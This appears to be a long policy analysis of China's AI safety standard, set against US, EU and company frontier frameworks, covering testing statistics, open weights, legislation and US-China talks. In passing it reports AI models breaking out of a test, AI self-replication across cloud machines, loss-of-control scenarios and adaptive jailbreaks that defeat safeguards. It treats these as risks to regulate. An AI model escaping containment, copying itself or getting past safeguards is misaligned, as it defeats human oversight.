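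The authorities would approve a filing only if the company had done both. Suppose a company files a model that can explain textbook virology but cannot work out why an experiment failed. Its framework might set the next threshold at useful help with troubleshooting experiments, and promise that once a model reached that threshold, only vetted users would get such help. When the company filed its next model, officials could compare the test results with the promise.

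The proposal leaves open who sets the thresholds. Companies could choose their own, as in California, or regulators could require particular safeguards at fixed levels of risk. Letting companies choose is easier to introduce, but a company could set its thresholds so high that its models never reach them. Fixed levels require regulators to know how much risk makes a safeguard necessary.

### The fit with China's emergency phases

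The four phases in TC260's emergency guide come from China's Emergency Response Law. Zhang and colleagues place their proposal mainly in the first two, prevention and monitoring. They compare it to building codes that stop fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes.

In the prevention phase, companies would write their frameworks, share information about threats and agree with the authorities on a channel for reporting incidents. In the monitoring phase, they would repeat the capability tests at set intervals and watch users' questions for signs of misuse. Cloud providers would look for AI systems copying themselves across their machines.

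The other two phases need separate measures. During an emergency, a company could withdraw the model from its own staff as well as the public, and cloud providers could cut off its computing power. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, and staff would rehearse past incidents and near misses.

The emergency guide grades incidents mostly by damage already done, so a capability threshold would trigger it earlier. But the researchers' comparison with earthquake monitoring is too generous, because a company testing its own model has a reason to want a low reading, unlike China's earthquake agency.

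### The case for using the existing system

Unlike California and the EU, China can require a company to get approval before launching a public service. A company that ignored a new test for frontier risks could not lawfully offer its chatbot in China.

Much of what an extension would need also exists already. Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Concordia AI test for dangerous capabilities. Providers must reassess a model after an important update and update their question banks every month, which is useful because new jailbreaks appear constantly. TC260 has also shown that it will set firm pass marks.

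Companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary safety commitments. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, had published a safety framework. Some signatories outside China had not published one either, bringing the total to eight of the twenty. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence but kept the results private. A filing requirement would at least let a regulator see such results.

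The proposal also doesn't require officials to agree on how near the danger is. A rule that applies only if a model shows a certain ability imposes little burden if no model ever shows it. This may appeal to Chinese officials who think loss of control is unlikely soon.

Zhang and colleagues cite the 2024 clause on long-term risks as a precedent, but it offers no model for a test because assessors never had to check it.

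### What a content test cannot measure

A content test checks a model's answers for listed risks, while a capability evaluation is meant to find the most the model can do. To draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, testers may train away its refusals, give it software tools, let it try a task many times or have specialists write the prompts.

A content assessor counts a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent as a good answer. A capability tester learns almost nothing from the same refusal, because a model can refuse whether or not it knows the method. The tester has to get around the refusal or use a version of the model that does not refuse.

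An answer can also look harmless and still add to a dangerous ability. Suppose 100 novices attempt a safe laboratory procedure that requires the same skills as growing a dangerous virus. Of the 50 who have only the internet, 10 percent succeed, compared with 40 percent of the 50 who can also ask the model. All of the model's answers could still pass a content check, because none of them need mention a weapon.

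A high score in such a trial is not a fault, unlike a forbidden slogan under the standard, because the same skill helps people develop vaccines. If regulators rejected every model above a certain level of biological ability, they would block useful products and give companies a reason to hide what their models can do. In a frontier safety framework, the score instead determines which safeguards the model needs. Regulators would therefore need to test the model's abilities and its safeguards separately, and a pass mark makes more sense for the safeguards.

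### Twenty questions about weapons

TC260 could respond with less effort by adding weapons to the list in Appendix A as a 32nd risk. Zhang and colleagues don't suggest this, and it would achieve very little, because Appendix B calls for a random sample from the whole question bank, with no share of the sample reserved for any one risk.

If a bank of 2,000 questions included the minimum of 20 on weapons, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, the same as for privacy. About 95 percent of samples would contain between 6 and 14. A model that gave usable instructions in reply to all ten would lose one percentage point. If 95 percent of its other answers were acceptable, it would score about 94 percent, and it would reach the pass mark of 90 percent even if only 91 percent of them were.

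Placing weapons in the core values group would raise the minimum to 50 questions, but the expected loss would still be only 2.5 points. The separate refusal test has a stricter pass mark of 95 percent but a similar weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse concern weapons, a draw of 300 will include about 12. The model can answer up to 15 of the 300 and still pass, so it could answer all 12 weapons questions.

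TC260 could fix the scoring by giving weapons questions their own pass mark. Under Appendix B, a provider complies with an item only if it achieves every expected result, and some checks, such as the one on personal data, already allow no failures. But ten questions are too few to make a no-failure rule reliable. A model that gave dangerous help on one request in ten would still have about a 35 percent chance of passing all ten.

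### Three thousand clean answers

The number of questions needed depends on how rare the failures must be. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent trials produce no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The test must then be long enough that a model failing at exactly that rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a clean result:

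0.999^*n* < 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 2,995

The assessor therefore needs about 3,000 trials on weapons alone, with no failures. That is three times the minimum sample for all 31 current risks combined. If the model failed once, the assessor would need about 4,700 trials for the same confidence.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive. Rewording 20 questions 150 times each would produce 3,000 answers but much less information than 3,000 independent trials, because a model that refuses one version of a question will probably refuse most of the others.

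Determined attackers violate both assumptions. They keep what works, change what doesn't and try again, rather than picking questions at random. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and software can automate the attempts. The large drop in DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety scores under adaptive jailbreaks suggests that a skilled attacker would do better.

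A better test of safeguards would measure how much effort it takes to get past them. The regulator could hire a team of specialists, give them a fixed number of hours and see whether they could get a complete set of dangerous instructions. The result would still depend on the team's skill, but the test would be closer to what the safeguards have to prevent.

### Models that never reach the public

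The standard has some rules on training, such as using the safety of a model's answers as a main measure of quality, but assessors normally don't check the records until the company wants to launch. Until then, the company could use a model with dangerous cyber skills internally without filing anything. Thieves might steal the model, or it might break out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July.

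A safety framework could partly solve this, because it would cover models the company has not yet built. Regulators could require the framework to include tests during training and before internal use, then check at the next filing that the company had run them. This would work for a company like DeepSeek, which already offers a public service.

A duty tied to public services would not cover a laboratory that has never offered one. To cover it, the duty would have to apply to developers, perhaps once a training run exceeded a set amount of computation, as in California and the EU. The Interim Measures exempt developers that offer no public service, so TC260 probably could not create this duty through a standard alone.

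### Weights that anyone can download

A company that publishes a model's weights may not be providing a "service" in the standard's sense, since other people run the model. Even if the company offers a chatbot that has passed the assessment, people who have the weights can train away the refusals. Testers would need to train them away before release too, and judge the model by what it can then do.

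*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on a model's demonstrated safety and the risks in context. Under this scheme, a company might first offer a model only through its own service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if the model proved safe enough after being modified. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a small voluntary step in this direction.

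Officials in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters, have begun to consider something similar. 每日商报 (2026) reports in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* that a draft regulation there would introduce graded safety assessments for open-source technology. But the draft's main aim is to promote the industry, and the newspaper gives no criteria for the grades.

National policy has favoured openness so far. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That may be changing. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release. China had new AI export controls by late October,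 but AI Safety in China described them as "not the end of open weight".

A standard that is too lax or too strict does harm. CNAS warns that if an open model passes a badly designed test, it spreads around the world. An overly strict rule would deprive defenders of useful tools. Axios reports, for example, that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests.

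### Secret questions and scarce experts

Providers now write their own test questions. That does little harm when the questions are about separatist slogans. But a good bank of weapons questions, with notes on which answers are correct, would help someone build a weapon. China has more than a thousand filed services, and under the present rules each provider would need its own bank. The questions would also lose their value if developers saw them in advance, because a company could train its model to refuse those questions and few others.

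A few accredited laboratories could hold the questions and run the tests, and companies would receive only the results. Less sensitive questions could identify models too weak to need further testing. The laboratories would need biologists, chemists and security specialists whom the authorities trusted with the material. They would also need versions of the models that don't refuse requests, which companies may hesitate to give to a laboratory that works with their competitors.

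Officials need expertise as well, because someone has to decide whether a rise from 10 to 40 percent in a novice trial calls for stronger safeguards. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem in US-China talks. It argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

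Chinese authorities are building a safety benchmark for large models to address concerns such as hallucinations (invented facts) and data leaks (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). But work on those problems would not by itself give officials the skills to judge a biology trial.

### Companies' fear of cost

Chinese companies already complain about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026). Trials with human participants can take weeks, a long time for companies that replace their models every few months. Zhang and colleagues cite research arguing that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

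Most filed services would not need these tests. Regulators could require them only from developers of the most capable models and let other companies rely on the results. China's registration system already works this way for products that call a model someone else has filed. Cheap automated tests could come first, followed by human trials only for models that scored well.

TC260 could also introduce the requirements gradually. The standard marks a few checks as optional, including whether a provider stores its safety annotations separately. A safety framework could start as another optional item while companies learn to write one. It should not stay optional for long, because the least careful developers would be most likely to skip it.

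Some problems would remain even if companies accepted the cost. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety frameworks work less well against dangers that nobody has thought to test for. They also warn that government systems can become rigid and that companies that assess themselves may under-report.

### Three legal routes

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the basic security standard | Uses an assessment that companies already undergo | Covers only public services |
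| Write a separate standard | Can have its own tests, tiers and scope | Companies may ignore it unless filing depends on it |
| Pass a law | Can cover training, internal use and published weights, with penalties | Slow, and nobody yet knows what it would contain |

Amending the standard looks simplest but could still take a long time. The present version took eleven months to go from public draft to final text, and another six to take effect. Several generations of models could appear in that time. A technical document like the February 2024 one would be quicker, and could introduce the tests while TC260 worked on the amendment.

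Zhang and colleagues also suggest a new standard, which would not have to fit capability tests into a scoring system designed for content. This would suit the CAC's recent practice. After version 2.0 of the Governance Framework came out, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding rules and was keeping its influence through TC260's guidance. But a new standard would create a checkpoint only if the CAC made filing depend on it, at least for the largest developers.

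That combination is probably the best first step, because it would be faster than passing a law and could use proper capability tests from the start. It would still miss laboratories without a public service and might miss companies that only publish weights, so covering them reliably would take legislation.

### China's AI law in late 2026

China has been promising an AI law for years. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned in 2024 to submit a draft to the legislature that year, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). In May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation. But Legal Daily reports that the legislature's own plan, published the same day, calls only for research and drafting, with a review if circumstances allow.

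On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning body, again promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, Caixin reported. The legislature has not yet voted on that law, but on 6 November it ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Chinese scholars disagree about whether one law is the right approach. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of an expert draft, is also listed as a drafter of the basic security standard. AI Safety in China reports her argument that AI requires changes to many laws, such as the road traffic law, and not just a single new one. For frontier risks, this could mean adding tests for biological weapons to the biosecurity law and incident reporting to the emergency law. Such changes might pass sooner than a single law, but each would cover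 only part of the problem.

Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also prefers to regulate one field at a time before passing a general law. Legal Daily's longer version of the interview lists filing and safety assessment among his priorities for the next three to five years. He wants to move them from departmental rules, such as the Interim Measures, into higher-ranking law when the time is right. That would give both requirements more authority, but they would still need capability tests to cover frontier risks.

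Several expert drafts contain useful provisions. The academy's model law would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment and to have a system for managing them, which Zhang and colleagues consider close to their own proposal. Model Law 2.0, from April 2024, would require licences only for activities on a "negative list", with registration for the rest. If that list included training the most capable models, small companies would avoid most of the cost. Another expert draft, updated in 2025, added whistleblower protection, according to AI Safety in China. This could matter for models used only inside a company, where employees may be the only people who know about a problem.

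The newest draft deals with more everyday matters. Version 2.0 of Zhejiang University's proposed AI law, released on 7 November 2026, has more detailed rules on what agents may do and who is liable for them. 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, asks, for example, whether the user must bear the loss when an agent orders the wrong meal. Courts will need answers to such questions, but the answers would do little to control a model that could help build a weapon. The draft also has no official status.

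Local laws may address frontier risks before the national standard does. *AI立法地方探路* (瞭望, 2026) describes local laws as a way to explore more forward-looking rules on AI safety. Hangzhou's graded assessment could become one such experiment if the final regulation keeps it and sets criteria that include dangerous capabilities.

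## What the differences say about national priorities

A Chinese standard for public chatbots and an American company's policy on biological weapons serve different purposes, so comparing them makes the two countries look further apart than they are. The generative AI profile that NIST published in July 2024 is a closer American counterpart to the Chinese list of 31 risks. It applies NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI and covers both everyday and severe harms. AgentCertified, a website about AI compliance, counts more than 200 suggested actions in the profile, all of them voluntary.

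### The Chinese list and the NIST profile

| NIST's twelve risks | Nearest entries on the Chinese list |
|---|---|
| Confabulation (confident but false output) | Inaccurate or unhelpful content, in sensitive services only |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence; harm to health |
| Data privacy | Privacy; personal information |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Nine kinds of discrimination |
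| Information integrity | False and harmful information |
| Intellectual property | Intellectual property; trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Obscenity and pornography; misuse of a likeness |
| Information security | None, but the main text covers attacks on the service |
| Value chain and component integration | None, but the main text covers open-source software and bought data |
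| CBRN information or capabilities | None |
| Environmental impacts | None |
| Human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance or emotional attachment) | None |

Seven of NIST's twelve risks have a clear counterpart on the Chinese list, and the main text of the Chinese standard partly covers two more. For example, the standard requires providers to defend their own services, but it has no test of whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, a risk NIST includes under information security. China covers emotional attachment to chatbots in separate rules on AI companions.

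Three Chinese entries have no American equivalent because they are political: subversion, separatism, and harm to the state's security, interests or image. NIST treats political content mainly as a problem of deception, such as using a model to run a disinformation campaign, and has no category for opinions that the government forbids.

Both documents also cover false information under similar headings, but the two governments would not always agree on what is false. When China Media Project asked GLM-4.5 about Taiwan's democratisation, using a sample question for the Chinese assessment, the model replied that no such process existed. An American tester would probably mark that answer as an error, while a Chinese assessor could see an accurate answer as a threat to national unity.

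The most important American addition is CBRN. The profile's table of contents, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, lists it first of twelve risks, but only because the order is alphabetical. The profile and the Chinese standard both leave out loss of control, one of the largest omissions in each, for similar reasons. NIST limited the profile to risks for which it already had evidence and excluded speculative ones from future systems, while the Chinese drafters limited their standard to problems that services "currently face". Only the profile covers CBRN weapons, although NIST sets no pass mark for that risk either.

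The profile has since lost much of its political support. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent framework. Neither step withdrew the profile, but making the same edits to it would affect three of its twelve risks (information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias) and leave the CBRN risk unchanged.

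Trump also ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order applies to government purchases, not to what companies may offer the public, so it is much narrower than China's filing rules. But Washington, too, has used AI policy to influence what models say about politics.

### The main documents side by side

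| Document | What it lists | What it measures with a number | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security standard | 31 risks, mostly in content | Share of acceptable data, answers and refusals | Formally nobody; in practice, providers that must file a public service | CAC |
| Governance Framework | Risks from invented facts to loss of control | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody, though regulators can refer to it |
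| NIST profile | Twelve risks, including CBRN | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody |
| American company frameworks | Mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Very little; most thresholds are in words | The company that wrote it | The company, and states where their laws apply |
| California and New York laws | Catastrophic risks | Deaths, damage, training compute, revenue and reporting deadlines | Large developers (in New York, from 2027) | State authorities |
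| EU code of practice | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation | Mostly deadlines and access for testers | Nobody directly, but providers can use it to meet duties under the AI Act | AI Office |

Only the basic security standard sets pass marks for a model's answers, and those marks mostly concern content security. The documents that deal most directly with catastrophic risk rely on written judgements. This difference could reflect each government's priorities, or just what is easy to count.

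### From a list of risks to a national priority

Anyone who infers a country's priorities from its standards is making four assumptions:

1. The drafters were free to choose which risks to include.
2. They wrote stricter rules for the risks they considered more important.
3. Their priorities match those of the country's leaders.
4. No other document or agency deals with the risks they left out.

If all four were true, the lack of an entry on biological weapons would show that China's leaders worry less about man-made epidemics than about separatist slogans.

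The standard's numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that stricter rules mark higher priorities. Appendix B requires at least 450 questions on discrimination but only 400 on core socialist values, while the minimum number of keywords is 900 for discrimination and 1,600 for core socialist values. The check on personal data is also stricter than the one on content, yet few people would conclude that the Party cares more about consent to data collection than about subversion. Enforcement is a better guide to priorities, and in 2026 the authorities acted much more visibly against forbidden content than against poor handling of training data.

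The Governance Framework covers two of the missing risks, weapons and loss of control. It remains unclear why those subjects have stayed in guidance.

### A content regulator writes content rules

One answer is that the job went to the CAC, an agency that specialises in content and that China Media Project describes as directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. Such an agency would probably write content rules for any new medium, and the CAC was already regulating recommendation algorithms before chatbots became popular. Companies also made up more than half of the standard's drafters, and they had little reason to volunteer for expensive tests.

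Responsibility for advanced AI in China is scattered. Asia Society names eight Chinese bodies with a stake in the technology, including the industry ministry, the state security ministry and the armed forces, but finds that Beijing has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. A CAC standard may therefore reflect that agency's duties more than the concerns of the whole government.

But leaders decide which agencies get power, and in several years they have not given any agency the authority to test for dangerous capabilities. That is some evidence that they consider such testing a low priority, though rivalry between ministries can also delay a decision that everyone considers important.

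### Rules follow what officials can test

Officials may also have left out catastrophic risks because nobody had a reliable test for them. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, accounted for this problem in the ranking it published in November 2025. According to Concordia AI, CAICT based priorities on a harm's severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked as a medium priority because they were likely, even though each did limited damage. Loss of control, despite its very high severity, ranked as medium-to-low because it was unlikely soon and the technology was immature.

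CAICT was thus ranking risks by what to work on now, not by which would be worst. It also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Still, low likelihood does not by itself justify a low priority. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten million people averages 1,000 deaths a year, twice as many as 100 accidents a year that kill five people each. Nobody has reliable figures for the likelihood and death toll of loss of control, so the ranking depends heavily on how CAICT weighed severity against likelihood.

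The same report does not discuss CBRN risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, has spoken publicly about their importance. A national standard can also leave out a risk that its drafters consider important, so an omission may not reflect national priorities.

The difficulty of testing for loss of control explains why China has no pass mark for it, but not why China imposes no duties at all for that risk. California requires companies to report certain incidents, and the European code requires them to explain why a model's risks are acceptable. Neither duty depends on a question bank, so Chinese regulators could have adopted something similar without waiting for better tests.

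### Behind the frontier

Chinese officials may have seen little need for rules on catastrophic risk while the most capable models were American. A country whose developers are behind has more time before its own models become dangerous, and its rules for domestic services cannot control models that foreign companies run abroad. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible serious threats to the information systems China most depends on.

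This probably explains part of the delay, but the gap is too short to justify the delay for long. CAISI measured the gap in months, while the basic security standard took effect well over a year after its public draft. A government that waited for its own developers to catch up before starting on a standard would finish too late.

If China lacked binding rules on dangerous capabilities mainly because its models were behind, such rules should appear as those models improve. By late 2026 there were some signs of movement toward them, such as planned safety standards covering development and reported talks about limiting access to the strongest models. Neither had yet produced a published test for biological weapons or loss of control.

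### Speeches and binding rules

Chinese leaders' statements cover catastrophic risk more than China's binding rules do. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Foreign minister Wang Yi repeated the idea in October and called for the United States and China to discuss globally applicable rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

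Official statements can serve purposes other than setting out priorities. A government white paper on arms control in November 2025 described the risks involving AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may have singled out chemicals to draw attention to a workshop China had just held with the international chemical weapons watchdog. The white paper is evidence of official concern, but it may have focused on chemicals more for diplomatic reasons than because officials considered them the worst danger.

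Experts and leaders do not always stress the same things, either. That same month, the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published an expert report that discussed threats to human survival and proposed ways to suspend risky experiments in an emergency. But the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

Binding rules are stronger evidence of national priorities than speeches because companies have to hire staff to comply and regulators have to check that they do. But rules take longer to change. The basic security standard reflects decisions from 2024 and early 2025, so it may miss a recent shift that already appears in speeches.

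The standard is good evidence that political control matters greatly to the Chinese state, which has spent years building and enforcing these rules. It is much weaker evidence that officials are unconcerned about catastrophe, because a standard can omit a risk for many reasons. The lack of any binding duty on frontier risks anywhere in China's regulatory system is stronger evidence of unconcern than a gap in one document.

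### How commentators read the evidence

China Media Project sees the standard as information control presented as safety. Alex Colville argues that Western researchers have been too quick to see agreement, and cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's remark that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville has strong evidence about what companies must do to launch a chatbot. But he goes too far when he writes that the test questions are not the usual kind about issues such as suicide or radicalisation, since the list includes extremism and harm to mental health.

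Colville also cites AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton's view that AI could cause a catastrophe by helping authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. If Hilton is right, strict content security could add to catastrophic risk. Most of the Western documents define a catastrophe in terms of deaths, injuries or damage, so such manipulation would not count as one. The European category of harmful manipulation comes closest to covering it.

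*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argued that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, though geopolitical competition and the drive for technological progress still shaped those priorities. The Governance Framework supports the claim that concern is growing. According to The Straits Times, the 2024 version said that AI might one day seek power and compete with humans for control, and the 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

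Carnegie's position is more cautious than its critics suggest. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and that its system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. They also pointed out that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control. This makes official concern about loss of control easier to believe, because a Party that wants to decide what chatbots say has reason to fear one it can't switch off, even if its officials don't share Western values.

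AI Frontiers' 2025 essay *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concludes that frontier safety comes second to AI development and economic growth in China. The essay examines the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere. The association has prominent leaders, including the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. But when the essay appeared, the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, and it dealt mainly with foreigners.

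The essay draws on Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie paper by the same authors, so neither independently supports the other. Their suggested test, whether Chinese companies keep their safety commitments, is a good one because it measures conduct. The early results were poor. None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek was missing when companies renewed the Chinese pledge in July 2025. DeepSeek's decision in 2026 to commission an outside risk assessment is weak evidence in the companies' favor.

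A broader comparison, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), showed more common ground. It analysed more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap on subjects including algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems. This overlap is useful for choosing what to discuss, but documents on the same subject can impose different duties. China's filing rules and its Governance Framework both deal with reliability, for instance, but only the filing rules can keep a chatbot off the market.

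These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Colville mostly describes what China enforces now, while Sheehan and Singer describe what officials have started to study and might enforce later. They disagree more about how likely China is to enforce what its officials are studying.

### The same inference applied to the West

Neither federal statutes nor company frameworks are a safe measure of how much the United States worries about catastrophic AI risk. Congress has not passed a law on it, which would suggest almost no interest, while the company frameworks would suggest that the country is among the most worried in the world. Anthropic's policy, for example, is a set of the company's own promises, and Anthropic weakened the central one in February 2026 without needing anyone's permission.

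Federal policy in 2026 mostly treated advanced AI as a matter of national security. According to Asia Society, an executive order in June set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Participation is voluntary. The order focuses on risks such as attacks on critical infrastructure, so it is not a general policy on catastrophic risk. The government has also used binding powers, including an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 for fear that adversaries would jailbreak it.

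CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the federal government, but it cannot stop a release. Its political position is also fragile. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his earlier work for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations, although it published assessments of Chinese models the following month. Observers would take such events in China as signs of how much the government valued independent testing, and should give them the same weight in the United States.

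Some of the most serious work does not appear in any public standard. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top secret setting. A researcher who judged American priorities only by published standards would miss this testing. China could have similar programmes, but that possibility is not evidence that it does.

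The inference from standards to national priorities is strongest for Europe, where the law requires assessment of severe risks and lets an agency impose fines. But the AI Office began enforcement with a very small evaluation team. If spending shows priorities better than legal texts do, Europe's commitment looks weaker.

### What China and the United States discussed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments had held official talks on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society reports that the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, mainly because generalist diplomats had run them without support from technical institutions.

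Talks resumed around the summit in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the delegations planned a protocol to keep the strongest models away from dangerous non-state groups. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. This is an American official's account of Chinese motives, but it is plausible, since limits on the most advanced models would mostly slow the country in the lead.

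In September, China and the US held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited the White House and proposed that the countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. The leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents.

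Even in this short agreement, the official American text refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", the term Trump prefers for all AI, while the Chinese text keeps "AI" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). A more practical problem is that neither side had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A model that broke out of a test might qualify, but so might a cyberattack that one government blamed on the other.

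Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered it one of the main achievements of the trip. The agreement appears to extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not explain how either country would check that the other was complying.

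The reported subjects of these talks (misuse by non-state groups, testing before release, serious incidents and human control) are close to those of the Western frontier frameworks. They did not include political content, the first concern of China's binding standard. Chinese officials are therefore willing to discuss risks with other countries that they do not yet require companies at home to address. The same is largely true of American officials. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI security risks while Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain the technology. From those remarks alone, China would seem the more cautious of the two.
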